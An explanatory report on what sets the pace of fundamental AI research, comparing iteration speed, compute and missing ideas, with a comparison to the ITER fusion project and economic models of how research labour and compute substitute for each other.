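# What Sets the Pace of Fundamental AI Research: Iteration Speed, Compute and Missing Ideas

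## What counts as research progress in AI and what goes into it

Artificial intelligence (AI) research is the search for methods that let computers do what otherwise takes human thought, such as recognising a face, translating a letter or proving a theorem. A modern AI system is a neural network, a mathematical function with millions to trillions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Developers train it by feeding it data and adjusting the parameters a little at a time to reduce its errors. Most AI research today is experimental because theory gives only loose guidance on which design will train well. Researchers have an idea, test it, learn from the result and try again.

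The slowest part of that loop limits how fast the field moves. If researchers lose most of their time writing and debugging code, better programming tools will speed them up. If they spend it waiting for computers, they need more chips. If the field needs a new idea, better tools and more chips may not help much. People who argue about this often misunderstand one another because they use the word "progress" for at least three different things.

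### Paradigms, methods and models

The rarest kind of progress is a new paradigm, a basic approach on which many later improvements build. One example is deep learning, which trains networks of many layers on large amounts of data. Another is the transformer, a network design from 2017. It underlies today's large language models, which learn by predicting the next word of a text and are used in chatbots. Before the transformer, a common choice for text was the LSTM (long short-term memory network), which reads a passage one word at a time and carries a running summary forward. The transformer instead compares the words of a passage directly with one another, and researchers could not have arrived at this design by refining the LSTM.

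Better methods within a paradigm are far more common than new paradigms. Examples include a new way of choosing training text, a different formula inside each layer, and a trick that keeps the numbers inside the network from growing too large. Each keeps the basic approach but makes it work better or cost less.

A more capable model may need no new method. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could hold a coherent conversation and write working code, while GPT-2 mostly produced incoherent text. Yet the research institute Forethought, in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), describes GPT-3 as basically a scaled-up version of GPT-2. In practice, better methods and better models are hard to separate, because a developer who learns to train a model with half the computation can either keep the saving or use it to train a larger, more capable model. According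 to Forethought, OpenAI did both with GPT-3.5, first making a cheaper version of about the same ability (GPT-3.5 Turbo) and then a more capable successor (GPT-4).

The measured speed of progress depends heavily on which of these we count. *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* (Douglas and Verstyuk, 2025) compares several long-run measures. The yearly output of AI papers and patents doubled about every ten years. The paper's index of performance, built from thousands of machine-learning tests, doubled in roughly two and a half to three years, and computing resources doubled in about two. None of these measures isolates paradigms. A count of papers, for example, gives the paper that introduced the transformer the same weight as one that describes a minor variation on it.

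### One turn of the research cycle

A research cycle is one round of having an idea, coding it, running the test, reading the result and choosing the next idea. For example, a researcher might work on optimizers, the rules that decide, after each batch of training data, how far and in which direction to move each parameter. The simplest, stochastic gradient descent, moves each parameter slightly in whatever direction reduces the error. Adam, a popular refinement, keeps a record of recent corrections and gives each parameter its own step size. The researcher might suspect that a further change would make the error fall faster.

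The idea for the new rule may have taken a minute or a year. Coding it might take an afternoon, plus time for debugging. The researcher then trains small language models on the same text, some with Adam and some with the new rule. Each run has to be repeated at several learning rates (the overall step size), because a good optimizer can look bad at the wrong one. The researcher then plots error against computation for both optimizers. If the new rule reaches a given error with less computation, the researcher tries it on a bigger model. If it doesn't, the researcher has to decide whether the idea or the test was wrong.

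Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) ran a series of such tests in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. They changed one component of a small transformer at a time and recorded how much computation each version needed to reach the same error on text outside the training set. Common schedules for varying the learning rate made almost no difference. The choice of optimizer mattered more, but changed the computation needed by less than a factor of two. They also compared Adam with stochastic gradient descent across models of different sizes and found that Adam's advantage stayed roughly constant. Researchers hope for this result because it means they can use a small test to predict what will happen in a large run.

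Researchers come up with the idea, write the code and judge the result. Testing the idea uses experiment compute, the computation spent on trying out research ideas. Training compute is the computation spent on a model that a company means to use or release. The same chips can often be used for both, so a company that starts a big training run may have fewer left for experiments. Both kinds of run need data, and a poor choice of text can spoil a comparison as easily as a bug can. Douglas and Verstyuk treat the computers as capital and the researchers as labour, and they stress that until now the capital has produced nothing without people to use it.

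Elapsed time is a separate input because money cannot always shorten it. Ten researchers with ten times the chips can try ten optimizers at once, but they still have to wait for a result before starting a test that depends on it. Forethought raises a similar problem for whole models, since each new generation might take months to train. That would slow even a company whose researchers were all AI systems, although Forethought thinks more efficient training could shorten the wait.

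### Compute multipliers and effective compute

Researchers compare methods by how much computation each one saves. If a new optimizer reaches the same performance with a third of the computation, its compute multiplier is 3. Gundlach and colleagues call this quantity a compute-equivalent gain and define it as f(C), where training with the new method on C/f(C) units of computation performs as well as training with the old method on C units. They write it as a function of C because some methods save a larger factor on a large run than on a small one.

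Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gains from better methods. Suppose a developer adopts a method with a multiplier of 3 and also makes the next training run ten times larger than the last. Effective compute has then grown by 3 × 10 = 30. With the old method, the developer would have needed a run thirty times the size of the last one to do as well. The definition in METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025) adds a practical allowance, giving the imaginary team with the old methods about three months to adapt them to the larger run. (METR is a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems.)

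Multiplying the gains from separate changes oversimplifies their combined effect, partly because the gains overlap. When Gundlach and colleagues combined all their changes, they measured a 7.9-fold gain over an LSTM, whereas multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7.

"The same performance" is hard to define too. Earlier work mostly judged language models by how well they predict text, but METR points out that this misses improvements made after the main training, such as those behind models that reason at length before they answer. For its own forecasting study, METR resorted to a hypothetical panel of experts who would judge the models' economic value. A new paradigm may make the problem worse, because if the old methods could not do a task at any affordable scale, there is no sensible multiplier to quote.

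### Measuring what models can do

Benchmarks measure what a model can do, regardless of how much computation went into it. A benchmark is a fixed set of test questions or tasks, and it stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research institute Epoch AI therefore combines 41 benchmarks into a capabilities index, which gives models of different dates scores on a single scale. A statistical calculation estimates the models' capabilities and the benchmarks' difficulty together. Models score high if they do well on hard benchmarks, and benchmarks count as hard if capable models do badly on them. A model from 2023 can be compared with one from 2026 even if they have no test in common, because a chain of other models with overlapping tests connects them.

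The units of the index are a convention. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* sets Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, on its medium setting, at 150. A 20-point gap between any two models is therefore equivalent to the gap between those two, but a model at 150 is not 15 per cent more intelligent than one at 130.

A time horizon has more familiar units. It is how long skilled people take on tasks that a model has a 50 per cent chance of completing. METR, which explains its method in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, pays professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity to do a set of tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It runs each AI model on the same tasks, fits a curve of success rate against human time, and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent. For GPT-5 that point was about 2 hours 17 minutes.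 On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and was inconsistent on the rest. The time horizon measures how hard a task the model can manage, not how long the model can work alone, and the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

These time-horizon estimates are rough. METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from under 2 hours to over 20 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that a tenfold increase from 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

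Neither measure directly counts new ideas. A company can raise its index score and its time horizon by training a much larger model with last year's methods, without discovering anything. Conversely, finding a successor to the transformer would change neither number until somebody trained a strong model with it. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at around twice the pace of a year earlier, but this does not imply that new ideas were arriving twice as often.

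The choice of tasks also matters. Most of METR's tasks have been self-contained, with answers that a program can check, unlike picking a research direction. Epoch AI notes that the recent acceleration in its own metrics is concentrated in programming and mathematics, where checking is easy. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026 and included longer and more open-ended tasks. For one task, models had to design new evaluations for METR's own researchers, who considered none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Designing an evaluation is closer to inventing a paradigm than fixing a bug is, though still some way from it.

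### What can hold research back

Iteration speed, compute and missing ideas limit different kinds of progress to different degrees. A developer who wants to build a more capable model with known methods mainly needs training compute. Someone improving a method has to run many tests, so the length of each cycle and the supply of compute for experiments matter most. A new paradigm is held up mainly by the lack of an idea, which may need only a few modest experiments once someone has it. These pairings are loose, because a new idea's value may not be clear without a lot of compute. In experiments by Gundlach and colleagues, the transformer's advantage over the LSTM grew with the size of the run, so a laboratory with few chips could have tested the transformer and seen little advantage.

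The limit also shifts as research speeds up. Amdahl's law, which takes its name from computer scientist Gene Amdahl's 1967 argument about parallel processors, gives the overall speedup. If a share p of the work becomes s times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole becomes 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s) times faster.

Suppose a research cycle takes ten days, five for coding and five for waiting on the test run. A tool that makes coding ten times faster cuts the cycle to five and a half days, a speed-up of about 1.8. Even instantaneous coding could only double the speed, because the test run would still take five days. After a tenfold coding speed-up, waiting for the computer already fills almost the whole cycle, and the main constraint is compute instead of programming time.

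Half is a realistic share to use. Some researchers interviewed for Epoch AI's *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D* described their jobs in ways that suggested AI agents able to write and debug experiments might automate half of their hours.

Amdahl's law assumes that the mix of work stays the same, but researchers can change it. When code takes less time to write, they may run three quick tests instead of deliberating over one. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, sees a sign of this in Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Suppose that they had once spent half their time coding, and that every piece of code required a fixed amount of other work. Their output of code could then have doubled at most. The eightfold rise means that the amount of other work per piece of code was not fixed,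 though Kwa allows that some of the extra code may be padding or barely useful. A contributor to the online discussion *Couldn’t the Amdahl’s Law argument work in the opposite direction* grants that an excellent choice of experiments can partly make up for slow ones, but maintains that the slowest step can still hold up a complex process.

Missing ideas are hard to include in a calculation of how research time is spent. Researchers can log the time they spend coding and waiting, but nobody could have said in 2015 what share of the remaining work was thinking of the transformer. Faster research cycles help if new ideas come from surprising results, but much less if everyone is investigating the wrong approaches.

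It is hard to tell from history how much missing ideas have slowed AI research. Researchers commonly blame the "AI winters" of 1974 to 1980 and 1987 to 2000 on intellectual obstacles and lost funding. Douglas and Verstyuk note that neither period stands out in their model, which predicts output from computing resources and the number of researchers alone. This may mean that missing ideas mattered less than people suppose, but the output measures that go back that far are mainly papers and patents, which researchers can keep producing even when the field lacks an idea it needs.

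## How fast the research cycle turns, compared with fusion reactors and other megaprojects

Nuclear fusion researchers have had the basic ideas for decades, yet progress is still slow, so fusion is a useful comparison for AI research, which may or may not be short of ideas. Fusion joins light atomic nuclei into heavier ones and releases energy, as in the Sun. Physicists know the laws that govern it, and many favour the same machine, the tokamak. This is a doughnut-shaped chamber in which magnets hold an extremely hot gas (a plasma) away from the walls. Thirty-five nations are building a giant tokamak called ITER in southern France.

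Sceptics in online debates have argued that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of human intellectual work, is at least as far away as commercial fusion power. They reasoned that fusion was still at least fifteen years off despite known physics, an agreed blueprint and tens of billions of dollars, while AGI had no theory comparable to nuclear physics, no agreed design and nothing like ITER's budget.

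Critics replied that track records matter more than the state of the theory. If experts keep finding fusion harder than they expected and AI easier, AI should arrive first. The sceptics answered that people have been too optimistic about thinking machines since Charles Babbage designed mechanical computers in the nineteenth century. Other critics doubted that well-understood technologies arrive first. Hitler's planned European railway network, with rails three metres apart, needed no new science, but nobody built it.

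### The three premises today

Engineers can calculate much of a reactor's behaviour before they build it and rule out designs that will not work, while AI researchers mostly have to run the test. But the same calculations show how hard fusion is. ITER's goal is to produce 500 megawatts of fusion power from 50 megawatts of heating. According to World Nuclear News' *In pictures* (2026), the plant may need another 300 megawatts of electricity while it runs, and it will generate none. As of September 2026, no fusion experiment had produced more electricity than its facility consumed, according to nuclear-news' *Nuclear fusion’s moment of truth* (2026).

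The premise that fusion has a blueprint and AI lacks one has weakened. AI developers now share a rough recipe. They train a very large transformer on text, then train it further on tasks and human feedback. A commenter on Heninger's *Racing Towards Fusion and AI* (2025) traces the change to GPT-3, when many people first saw that the approach was working. Nobody has proved that the recipe leads to AGI, but models trained this way already complete programming tasks that take skilled people hours. Meanwhile, fusion has less of an agreed blueprint than the sceptics assumed. The European Commission declined to favour any one technology in the fusion strategy it published in December 2026, according to *Brussels bets on fusion power in race for potential €2 trillion global market* (Feore, 2026).

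A single AI company can now spend in a few years a sum comparable to what ITER's members are spending over decades. Epoch AI puts OpenAI's spending on computing at roughly $13 billion in mid-2025, up from about $6 billion a year earlier. Estimates of ITER's cost disagree, partly because most members contribute components instead of cash. Voltgrid News' *ITER Installs 7th of 9 Tokamak Modules in 1,400-Tonne Lift* (2026) gives €22 billion for the whole project, while Feore reports that the European Court of Auditors put Europe's share alone at €25.8 billion. Private investment in fusion is growing too, but the record $3.8 billion that start-ups raised in the first eight months of 2026 is well short of OpenAI's spending on computing.

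ITER's schedule has slipped repeatedly. The most important date is the start of operation with deuterium and tritium, the heavy forms of hydrogen that a power plant would use as fuel. The original plan set this for 2026. *New schedule agreed for Iter fusion project* (World Nuclear News) reports the 2010 revision, and *The ITER project progress* (Becoulet, 2025) sets out the 2016 and 2024 plans.

| Year of the plan | First plasma or first research | Deuterium–tritium operation | Wait from the year of the plan |
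|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | November 2019 | March 2027 | 17 years |
| 2016 | End of 2025 | 2035 | 19 years |
| 2024 | 2034 | 2039 | 15 years |

After fourteen years of work, the expected wait for full fusion operation at ITER had shrunk by only two years. The sceptics gave fusion less than an even chance of producing net energy by ITER's 2035 target, and ITER will now miss that date even if it keeps to its current schedule. They were right to doubt fusion's timetable, but that timetable was a poor guide to AI's. Between ITER's 2016 and 2024 plans, AI developers went from networks that could barely write a coherent paragraph to chatbots that could write working programs. One reason for the difference may be that AI researchers can try something, see what went wrong and try again more often than fusion researchers can.

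### Why repetition makes projects faster

Bent Flyvbjerg, an Oxford professor who has studied very large projects for more than thirty years, argues that their success depends on whether the design consists of repeatable modules and how quickly builders can get from one repetition to the next. Builders can use what they learned from one module on the next, and they can experiment with a few modules before committing to the full project. Somebody who builds a single, custom-made thing has to get it right the first time, which people are bad at.

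In *Four Ways to Scale Up*, Flyvbjerg (2021) traces the idea to a programme he helped plan in Nepal, which built 20,000 schools and classrooms. Villages chose from a few standard designs based on the steepness of the site. Builders covered the first 19 districts in about a year, then applied what they had learned to the rest of the 75 districts and finished years ahead of schedule.

Manuel Melis Maynar did something similar with tunnels when he ran the expansion of the Madrid Metro. He worked out how much tunnel one boring machine and its crew could best deliver, typically three to six kilometres in 200 to 400 days. He then divided the network into pieces of that length and had up to six machines digging at once. The stations followed one modular design. Crews compared their progress with each other, and Melis could see which teams did best and hire them again. The metro added 56 kilometres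 of line between 1995 and 1999 and 75 kilometres in the next four years. Flyvbjerg says it cost half the industry average and took half the time, in an extract reprinted in Conversable Economist's *Holding Down Costs of Megaprojects* (2021).

Shorter projects also leave less time for things to go wrong. Saïd Business School gives the example of a pandemic that strikes once a century. A 10-to-15-year project has a 10 to 15 per cent chance of running into one, compared with 3 per cent for a three-year project.

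The evidence for Flyvbjerg's rule is broad but imperfect. According to the Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *What Lego*, he draws on about 16,000 completed projects in 136 countries, so the database leaves out projects that are still running years late. Modular projects may also do well because they tend to be simpler. Madrid is better evidence about construction than about research, because one of Melis's rules was to use no new technology, and AI researchers can't adopt that rule. The advantage of getting a result early enough to change the next attempt does carry over to research.

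### When learning slows a project down

Flyvbjerg's example of the opposite is Monju, a Japanese fast-breeder reactor designed to produce more nuclear fuel than it used. Its builders did everything once, and everything was extremely complex. Acquisition Talk's *Flyvbjerg forcefully explains why megaprojects should be more modular* quotes him describing the result as "negative learning", meaning that the more the team learned, the more obstacles and extra work it found.

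Finding a fault in its first wind turbine helps a factory make the second one better. Engineers who find a fault in a one-off reactor have no second reactor to improve, so they have to undo work on the one they have. The later they find the fault, the more finished work they have to take apart.

This happened at ITER, where a crew lowered the first complete module of the tokamak's core, one of nine wedge-shaped pieces, into the pit in May 2022. Engineers then concluded that the edges of the vacuum vessel sectors, which form the chamber's steel walls, were too far out of shape to weld together in place. Some of the misalignments reached two centimetres, according to Nuclear Engineering International. Engineers also found corrosion and leaks in the cooling pipes of the thermal shields. Workers had to lift the module out, take it apart and repair it in a workshop, and they had to replace roughly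 23 kilometres of pipe.

ITER's crews sped up once they began repeating the same task. They have installed seven modules since April 2025, and the ITER Organization told World Nuclear News that experience from each lift had increased the pace of the work. The sixth lift, in July 2026, took 30 hours. The seventh, in November, took about 24, although the crew had to fit the module between two others with less than five centimetres to spare on each side. The project is now about six months ahead of its 2024 schedule.

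But a crew that does nine lifts learns only how to lift modules. Physicists will have to wait until 2034 to start finding out how ITER's plasma behaves. If they then need a different machine, somebody will have to design and build it.

### How many cycles fit into ten years

ITER's builders began construction in 2010 and plan to start research in 2034, so a decade is less than half of one cycle. AI research cycles vary widely in length. Epoch AI uses two months as an illustrative length for a large training run. Building a data centre first usually adds one to two years. Small experiments have no standard length, so the table reuses the assumed ten-day cycle from the Amdahl's law example.

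| What researchers try | Length of one cycle | Cycles in ten years |
|---|---|---|
| A fusion reactor on ITER's scale | 24 years | 0.4 |
| A model that needs a new data centre | 14 to 26 months | 5 to 9 |
| A large training run on existing chips | 2 months | 60 |
| A small experiment | 10 days | 365 |

These figures assume that each cycle starts the moment the last one ends. Developers need time between runs to prepare data and decide what to train, so sixty large runs in a row is the most a developer could do. A company can run many small experiments at the same time, so its total can exceed 365, which is the length of the longest chain in which each experiment builds on the previous result.

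The length of a training run comes from a simple division:

T = C / (N × s × u)

Here C is the number of calculations the run needs, N is the number of chips, s is the top speed of one chip and u is the fraction of that speed it reaches in practice. In Epoch AI's example, 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, each with a top speed of about 10<sup>15</sup> calculations a second, run at 30 per cent of that speed and do around 10<sup>24</sup> calculations in two months. With ten times as many chips, the same run would in principle take six days, but the chips lose some time exchanging results. Developers who get more chips also often train a bigger model instead of finishing sooner, so the wait stays long even as the hardware improves.

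Software research is therefore much faster than reactor research. A large training run, which is the fairer comparison with ITER, is more than a hundred times faster. A small AI experiment is nearly 900 times faster, but fusion researchers also do small experiments on existing machines, and they need ITER for the questions they can't answer with those. How much the faster small experiments speed up AI research depends on where researchers lose their time and on how well small results predict what happens in a large model.

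### Where the time goes in an AI experiment

Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) reports on interviews conducted in March 2024 with five current and former researchers at leading AI companies. The interviewers asked them to imagine that AI had replaced every employee of their company with 30 digital copies, each thinking 30 times as fast. This would multiply the total amount of thinking by 900, while the supply of compute grew as before. The researchers estimated how much faster one of their own past projects would have gone, and how much faster the whole field would move.

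| Researcher | Speed of one past project | Progress of the whole field | Gain from using smaller experiments where possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 times | 10 years in 4 or 5 | 5% |
| 2 | 2 to 10 times | 5 years in 1.5 | More than from removing all bugs |
| 3 | 8 to 11 times, perhaps far more | 60 years in 3 | 10 times |
| 4 | 10 times | 10 years in 3 or 4 | "Massively speeds things up" |
| 5 | No estimate | 10 years in 1 or 2 | 15 to 20% |

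Nobody's main estimate was close to 900. Most of the researchers said the main limit was how long experiments take to run. One said compute was already limiting experiments in 2024, because a backlog of runs was waiting for chips.

We can work backwards from these answers with Amdahl's law. If making all the human work in a project instantaneous would speed it up only 1.5 times, the other two-thirds of the original time went to something else, mainly waiting for runs. If the project would go ten times faster, waiting took up only a tenth of the original time. So Researcher 1 and Researcher 4 seem to have had very different projects in mind, or very different views about how far better planning can reduce the number of runs. We can't tell which from this calculation, because the imaginary workforce would also have chosen better experiments.

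In small experiments, most of the time goes to coding both the experiment and the new feature it tests. Better programming tools therefore let researchers run many more small experiments. In large experiments, the run takes up more of the time, and researchers have usually already found the bugs at a smaller scale. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, tends to have more bugs than other kinds of training, so it would gain more from error-free code.

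One researcher thought that confused research questions wasted more time than bugs in the code. A team can build an experiment, look at the results and only then realise that the question made no sense. It loses the whole cycle even though the code worked. Avoiding such mistakes would save a lot of time, but typing faster would not help a team avoid them.

The interviewers spoke to only five people, whom they found through their own networks, and they warn that these views best represent researchers who expect fairly rapid progress. Since the interviews, AI agents have taken over much of the coding at the leading companies, so waiting for runs to finish probably now takes up a larger share of the cycle. How far extra researchers, human or artificial, can make up for scarce chips is a separate question.

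### When small experiments mislead

A quick experiment on a small model is useful only if the result also holds for a large one. Often it does, but the interviewed researchers gave two examples of methods that may fail at small scale and work at large scale. One was the generative adversarial network, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to tell them from real ones. The other was reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and developers train the model to give the kind people prefer. It works on GPT-3 and GPT-4 but might not have improved GPT-1 or GPT-2. A likely reason is that people have little to choose between when a model can hardly produce a sensible answer.

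A company that tested human feedback only on GPT-2 could have dropped one of the methods behind modern chatbots, just as a small test could have underestimated the transformer. Small tests can also overestimate a method, when it helps a small model learn something that a large model would have learned anyway.

Researchers can reduce the danger by looking for the smallest model on which the effect still appears, or by testing at several sizes and extending the trend. They disagree about how much this would help. Researcher 1 thought that using smaller experiments wherever possible would speed up experimental work by 5 per cent, while Researcher 3 thought it would make the work ten times faster. Much of the argument about whether AI could speed up its own development comes from that disagreement. Cheap labour and a modest number of chips can produce a lot of progress if small experiments are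 a good guide to large ones, but otherwise somebody still has to pay for the large run and wait for it.

The need for real-world data also slows some AI research. One interviewee pointed out that robotics has a severe shortage of such data, and that anyone who uses AI to predict how proteins fold or to control a fusion reactor needs real measurements to check the answer. In those fields, it might make sense to put extra thinking into building laboratories that give faster feedback.

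### Frontier AI's own megaprojects

The largest AI models now depend on construction projects of the kind Flyvbjerg studies. Epoch AI has estimated how much each level of investment in computing adds to the lead time, the wait between planning a new model and deploying it.

| Investment in computing | What the developer needs | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Under $30 million | Rented chips | About zero |
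| $30 million to $1 billion | Purchased chips | Half a year |
| $3 billion | A new data centre | 1 to 2 years |
| $10 billion to $30 billion | A very large data centre or a power plant | 2 to 3 years |
| $30 billion | A major upgrade to a chip factory | 2 years |
| $300 billion | A new, cutting-edge chip factory | 4 to 5 years |

For much of the 2010s, a team could stay near the frontier by renting chips, sometimes at a few hours' notice. Frontier developers now need their own data centres. The quickest build on Epoch AI's list is Colossus, which xAI filled with over 100,000 H100 chips in 122 days. At the slow end, Meta expects its Hyperion data centre in late 2029 or 2030, four to five years after the project began.

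Epoch AI's best guess is that every tenfold increase in a company's computing adds about a year to the lead time. It expects investors to fund one expansion and check that it earns money before funding a bigger one, so longer lead times slow growth. In mid-2025 OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of computing, and the total was growing about 2.2-fold a year. At that rate a company would own a trillion dollars' worth around 2030. With the longer lead times, Epoch AI puts the date at around 2035.

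That forecast depends heavily on investors waiting for each result. If a company instead orders a new data centre every year, before the last one has paid off, it will receive one every year after the initial three-year wait. Fusion projects can overlap less, because the design of the next reactor should depend on what physicists learn from the current one, while a data centre's design hardly depends on how well the last model did. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the true delay per tenfold increase might be a few months instead of a year, and that companies can save time by applying for permits before they have the money.

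Another advantage of data centres is that developers can build them in parts and use each part once it is finished, whereas a reactor that is 95 per cent complete is useless. Tesla's battery factory in Nevada, one of Flyvbjerg's success stories, began production in its first finished section before most of the building existed. Developers build very large data centres the same way, one building at a time. A data centre with half its chips can run half as many experiments.

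These megaprojects limit how quickly the supply of compute can grow, and thus how many large training runs a company can do, but they do not slow AI research to the pace of fusion research. Epoch AI notes that companies could keep enlarging their training runs for another year or two by giving them a bigger share of the chips. That would leave fewer chips for experiments.

### When faster cycles help

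Faster cycles help most when a small experiment predicts what a large one will show and each result points to the next thing to try. Tuning an optimizer is a good example, at least where its advantage stays the same as models grow. Faster cycles help less when the results are noisy or the question is wrong, and they may not help at all when the effect appears only at a scale the experiment doesn't reach. Better theory could reduce these failures by helping researchers judge which small results to trust.

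Suppose a company tests 100 ideas on small models, and 10 of them would improve a large model. The small tests pass half of the good ideas and a tenth of the bad ones, which leaves 14 candidates for larger runs, 5 good and 9 bad. Now suppose better tools make the small tests ten times faster, and the researchers have ten times as many ideas of the same quality. In the same period they will have 140 candidates. Unless they also have ten times the compute for large runs, most of those candidates will have to wait.

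The small test also rejected 5 good ideas from every 100. If random noise was the cause, faster cycles can help by letting researchers repeat the test more often. The random error in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of repetitions, so a hundred repetitions make it ten times smaller. But if those ideas work only in large models, repeating the small test will just make researchers more confident in the wrong answer.

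## How experiment compute and researchers' work combine

A laboratory that can't get more chips can still hire more researchers or run AI systems that do researchers' work. They can check code, plan better tests and throw out weak ideas before those ideas use any compute. How much this speeds up research depends on how well thinking can replace experiments. Economists have a standard formula for this kind of question, and much of the debate about AI research is now about the value of one number in it.

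### The production function

A production function gives the output that a set of inputs yields. This one has a constant elasticity of substitution, so economists call it a CES function:

Y = (αL<sup>ρ</sup> + (1 − α)K<sup>ρ</sup>)<sup>1/ρ</sup>

Here Y is the pace of research progress, L is research labour and K is experiment compute. Today's value of each is 1, so L = 10 means ten times the present labour. The weight α sets how much labour counts compared with compute, and ρ sets how easily one can replace the other. Economists usually convert ρ into the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ).

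If σ is above 1, a laboratory can make up for a shortage of compute with enough labour. If σ is below 1, labour and compute are complements, like bakers and ovens. A few more bakers may get more bread out of one oven, but the oven eventually sets the limit. If σ is 0, the laboratory needs the two in fixed proportions, and extra labour on its own adds nothing. If σ is exactly 1, ρ is 0 and the formula simplifies to Y = L<sup>α</sup>K<sup>1−α</sup>, which economists call a Cobb–Douglas function.

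If α is 0.5 and a company increases its labour tenfold without getting any more compute, then at σ = 1 progress speeds up by a factor of the square root of 10, or about 3.2. At ρ = −0.2, the calculation takes a few more steps. 10 to the power −0.2 is 0.63, the average of 0.63 and 1 is about 0.815, and raising that to the power −5 gives a speedup of 2.8. The same steps at ρ = −0.4 give 2.4.

| Research labour (today = 1) | Pace at σ = 1 (ρ = 0) | Pace at σ = 0.83 (ρ = −0.2) | Pace at σ = 0.71 (ρ = −0.4) |
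|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 10 | 6.0 | 3.9 |
| 1,000 | 32 | 10 | 4.9 |
| 100,000 | 316 | 20 | 5.5 |
| Without limit | No ceiling | 32 | 5.7 |

The ceilings appear because, when ρ is negative, L<sup>ρ</sup> shrinks towards zero as L grows. This leaves only the compute term, so the pace approaches 0.5<sup>1/ρ</sup>, which is 2<sup>5</sup> = 32 for ρ = −0.2 and 2<sup>2.5</sup>, or about 5.7, for ρ = −0.4. A company that had increased its labour tenfold could hardly tell from its own progress which column it was in, though the difference would be obvious after a thousandfold increase.

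### How much weight labour has

Douglas and Verstyuk model long-run AI progress as a Cobb–Douglas function with a weight of 0.8 on researchers (α) and 0.2 on compute, so 1 per cent more researchers yields 0.8 per cent more output. Ten times the researchers would make progress 6.3 times as fast, while ten times the compute would make it only 1.6 times as fast. The low weight on compute would explain why papers and patents grew so much more slowly than computing power. If compute doubles every two years, it contributes one doubling of output every ten years.

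Douglas and Verstyuk took the 0.8 from payroll's share of output in the American research and development industry, not from data on AI. The reasoning is that a company would move a dollar from salaries to equipment if that produced more research. Once no such move helps, each input's share of spending equals its elasticity.

Frontier AI companies divide their spending very differently from the average research firm. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that researchers' salaries made up around a third of the cost of training models. By the same reasoning, labour's weight would be about a third, and ten times as many researchers would make progress only 2.2 times as fast.

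Neither figure helps estimate σ. Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that σ is 1, which rules out a ceiling. Their model fits the past reasonably well, but for most of that period nobody had a huge amount of labour and very little compute, so the fit is weak evidence about what would happen in that situation.

### Opposite answers from the same four companies

The first estimate of σ from AI companies' own behaviour came from two economists, Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* They made use of a large change in prices. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became far cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If compute substitutes easily for labour, companies should have responded by buying much more compute per employee. If research needs the two in fixed proportions, they should have kept the ratio the same. The equation is:

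ln(K/L) = σ ln(w/r) + constant

Here w is the wage and r is the price of a unit of compute. When wages double relative to the price of compute, a company with σ = 1 doubles its compute per employee, and a company with σ = 0 doesn't change it. The estimate of σ is the slope of the line through the data.

The 27 data points cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and the Chinese company DeepSeek, starting in 2014 for DeepMind but only in 2023 for DeepSeek. AI companies publish few of the necessary figures, so Whitfill and Wu had to piece them together.

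| Quantity | Source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Labour | Headcounts from the business database PitchBook | Includes staff who do no research |
| Wages | Financial statements of DeepMind (2014–2023) and OpenAI (2016–2018), otherwise job adverts and salary websites | Much estimation outside the financial statements |
| Price of compute | Rental prices of the chips each company probably used | Guesswork about the mix of chips |
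| Training compute | Epoch AI's database of notable models, added up by year | Repeats the previous year's figure when a company released no major model |
| Experiment compute | One-third of training compute | The ratio comes from one news report about OpenAI in 2024 |

With compute measured in raw calculations, the estimate of σ was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34. Allowing for errors in the underlying data roughly doubles that uncertainty. At σ = 2.58 and α = 0.5, ten times the labour would make progress 4.6 times faster, and there would be no limit to how much adding labour could speed it up.

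But a raw calculation buys less research than it used to if experiments have to grow along with the models. A run that was close to the frontier in 2018 would be a toy today. Whitfill and Wu therefore tried a different version, which replaces compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a company can afford:

E = x × (experiment compute / training compute)

The factor x accounts for researchers learning from tests smaller than the real run. If they can trust a test a thousandth the size, x is 1,000. The value of x doesn't affect the estimate of σ as long as it stays constant.

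This version gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Taken literally, a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the company can also run more near-frontier experiments.

The two versions give different results because one uses the price of a calculation and the other uses the price of a near-frontier experiment. The price of a calculation fell while compute per employee rose, which looks like companies substituting compute for researchers' work. But training runs grew so quickly that the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies kept paying for these experiments instead of hiring more researchers, which suggests that extra researchers couldn't have replaced the experiments.

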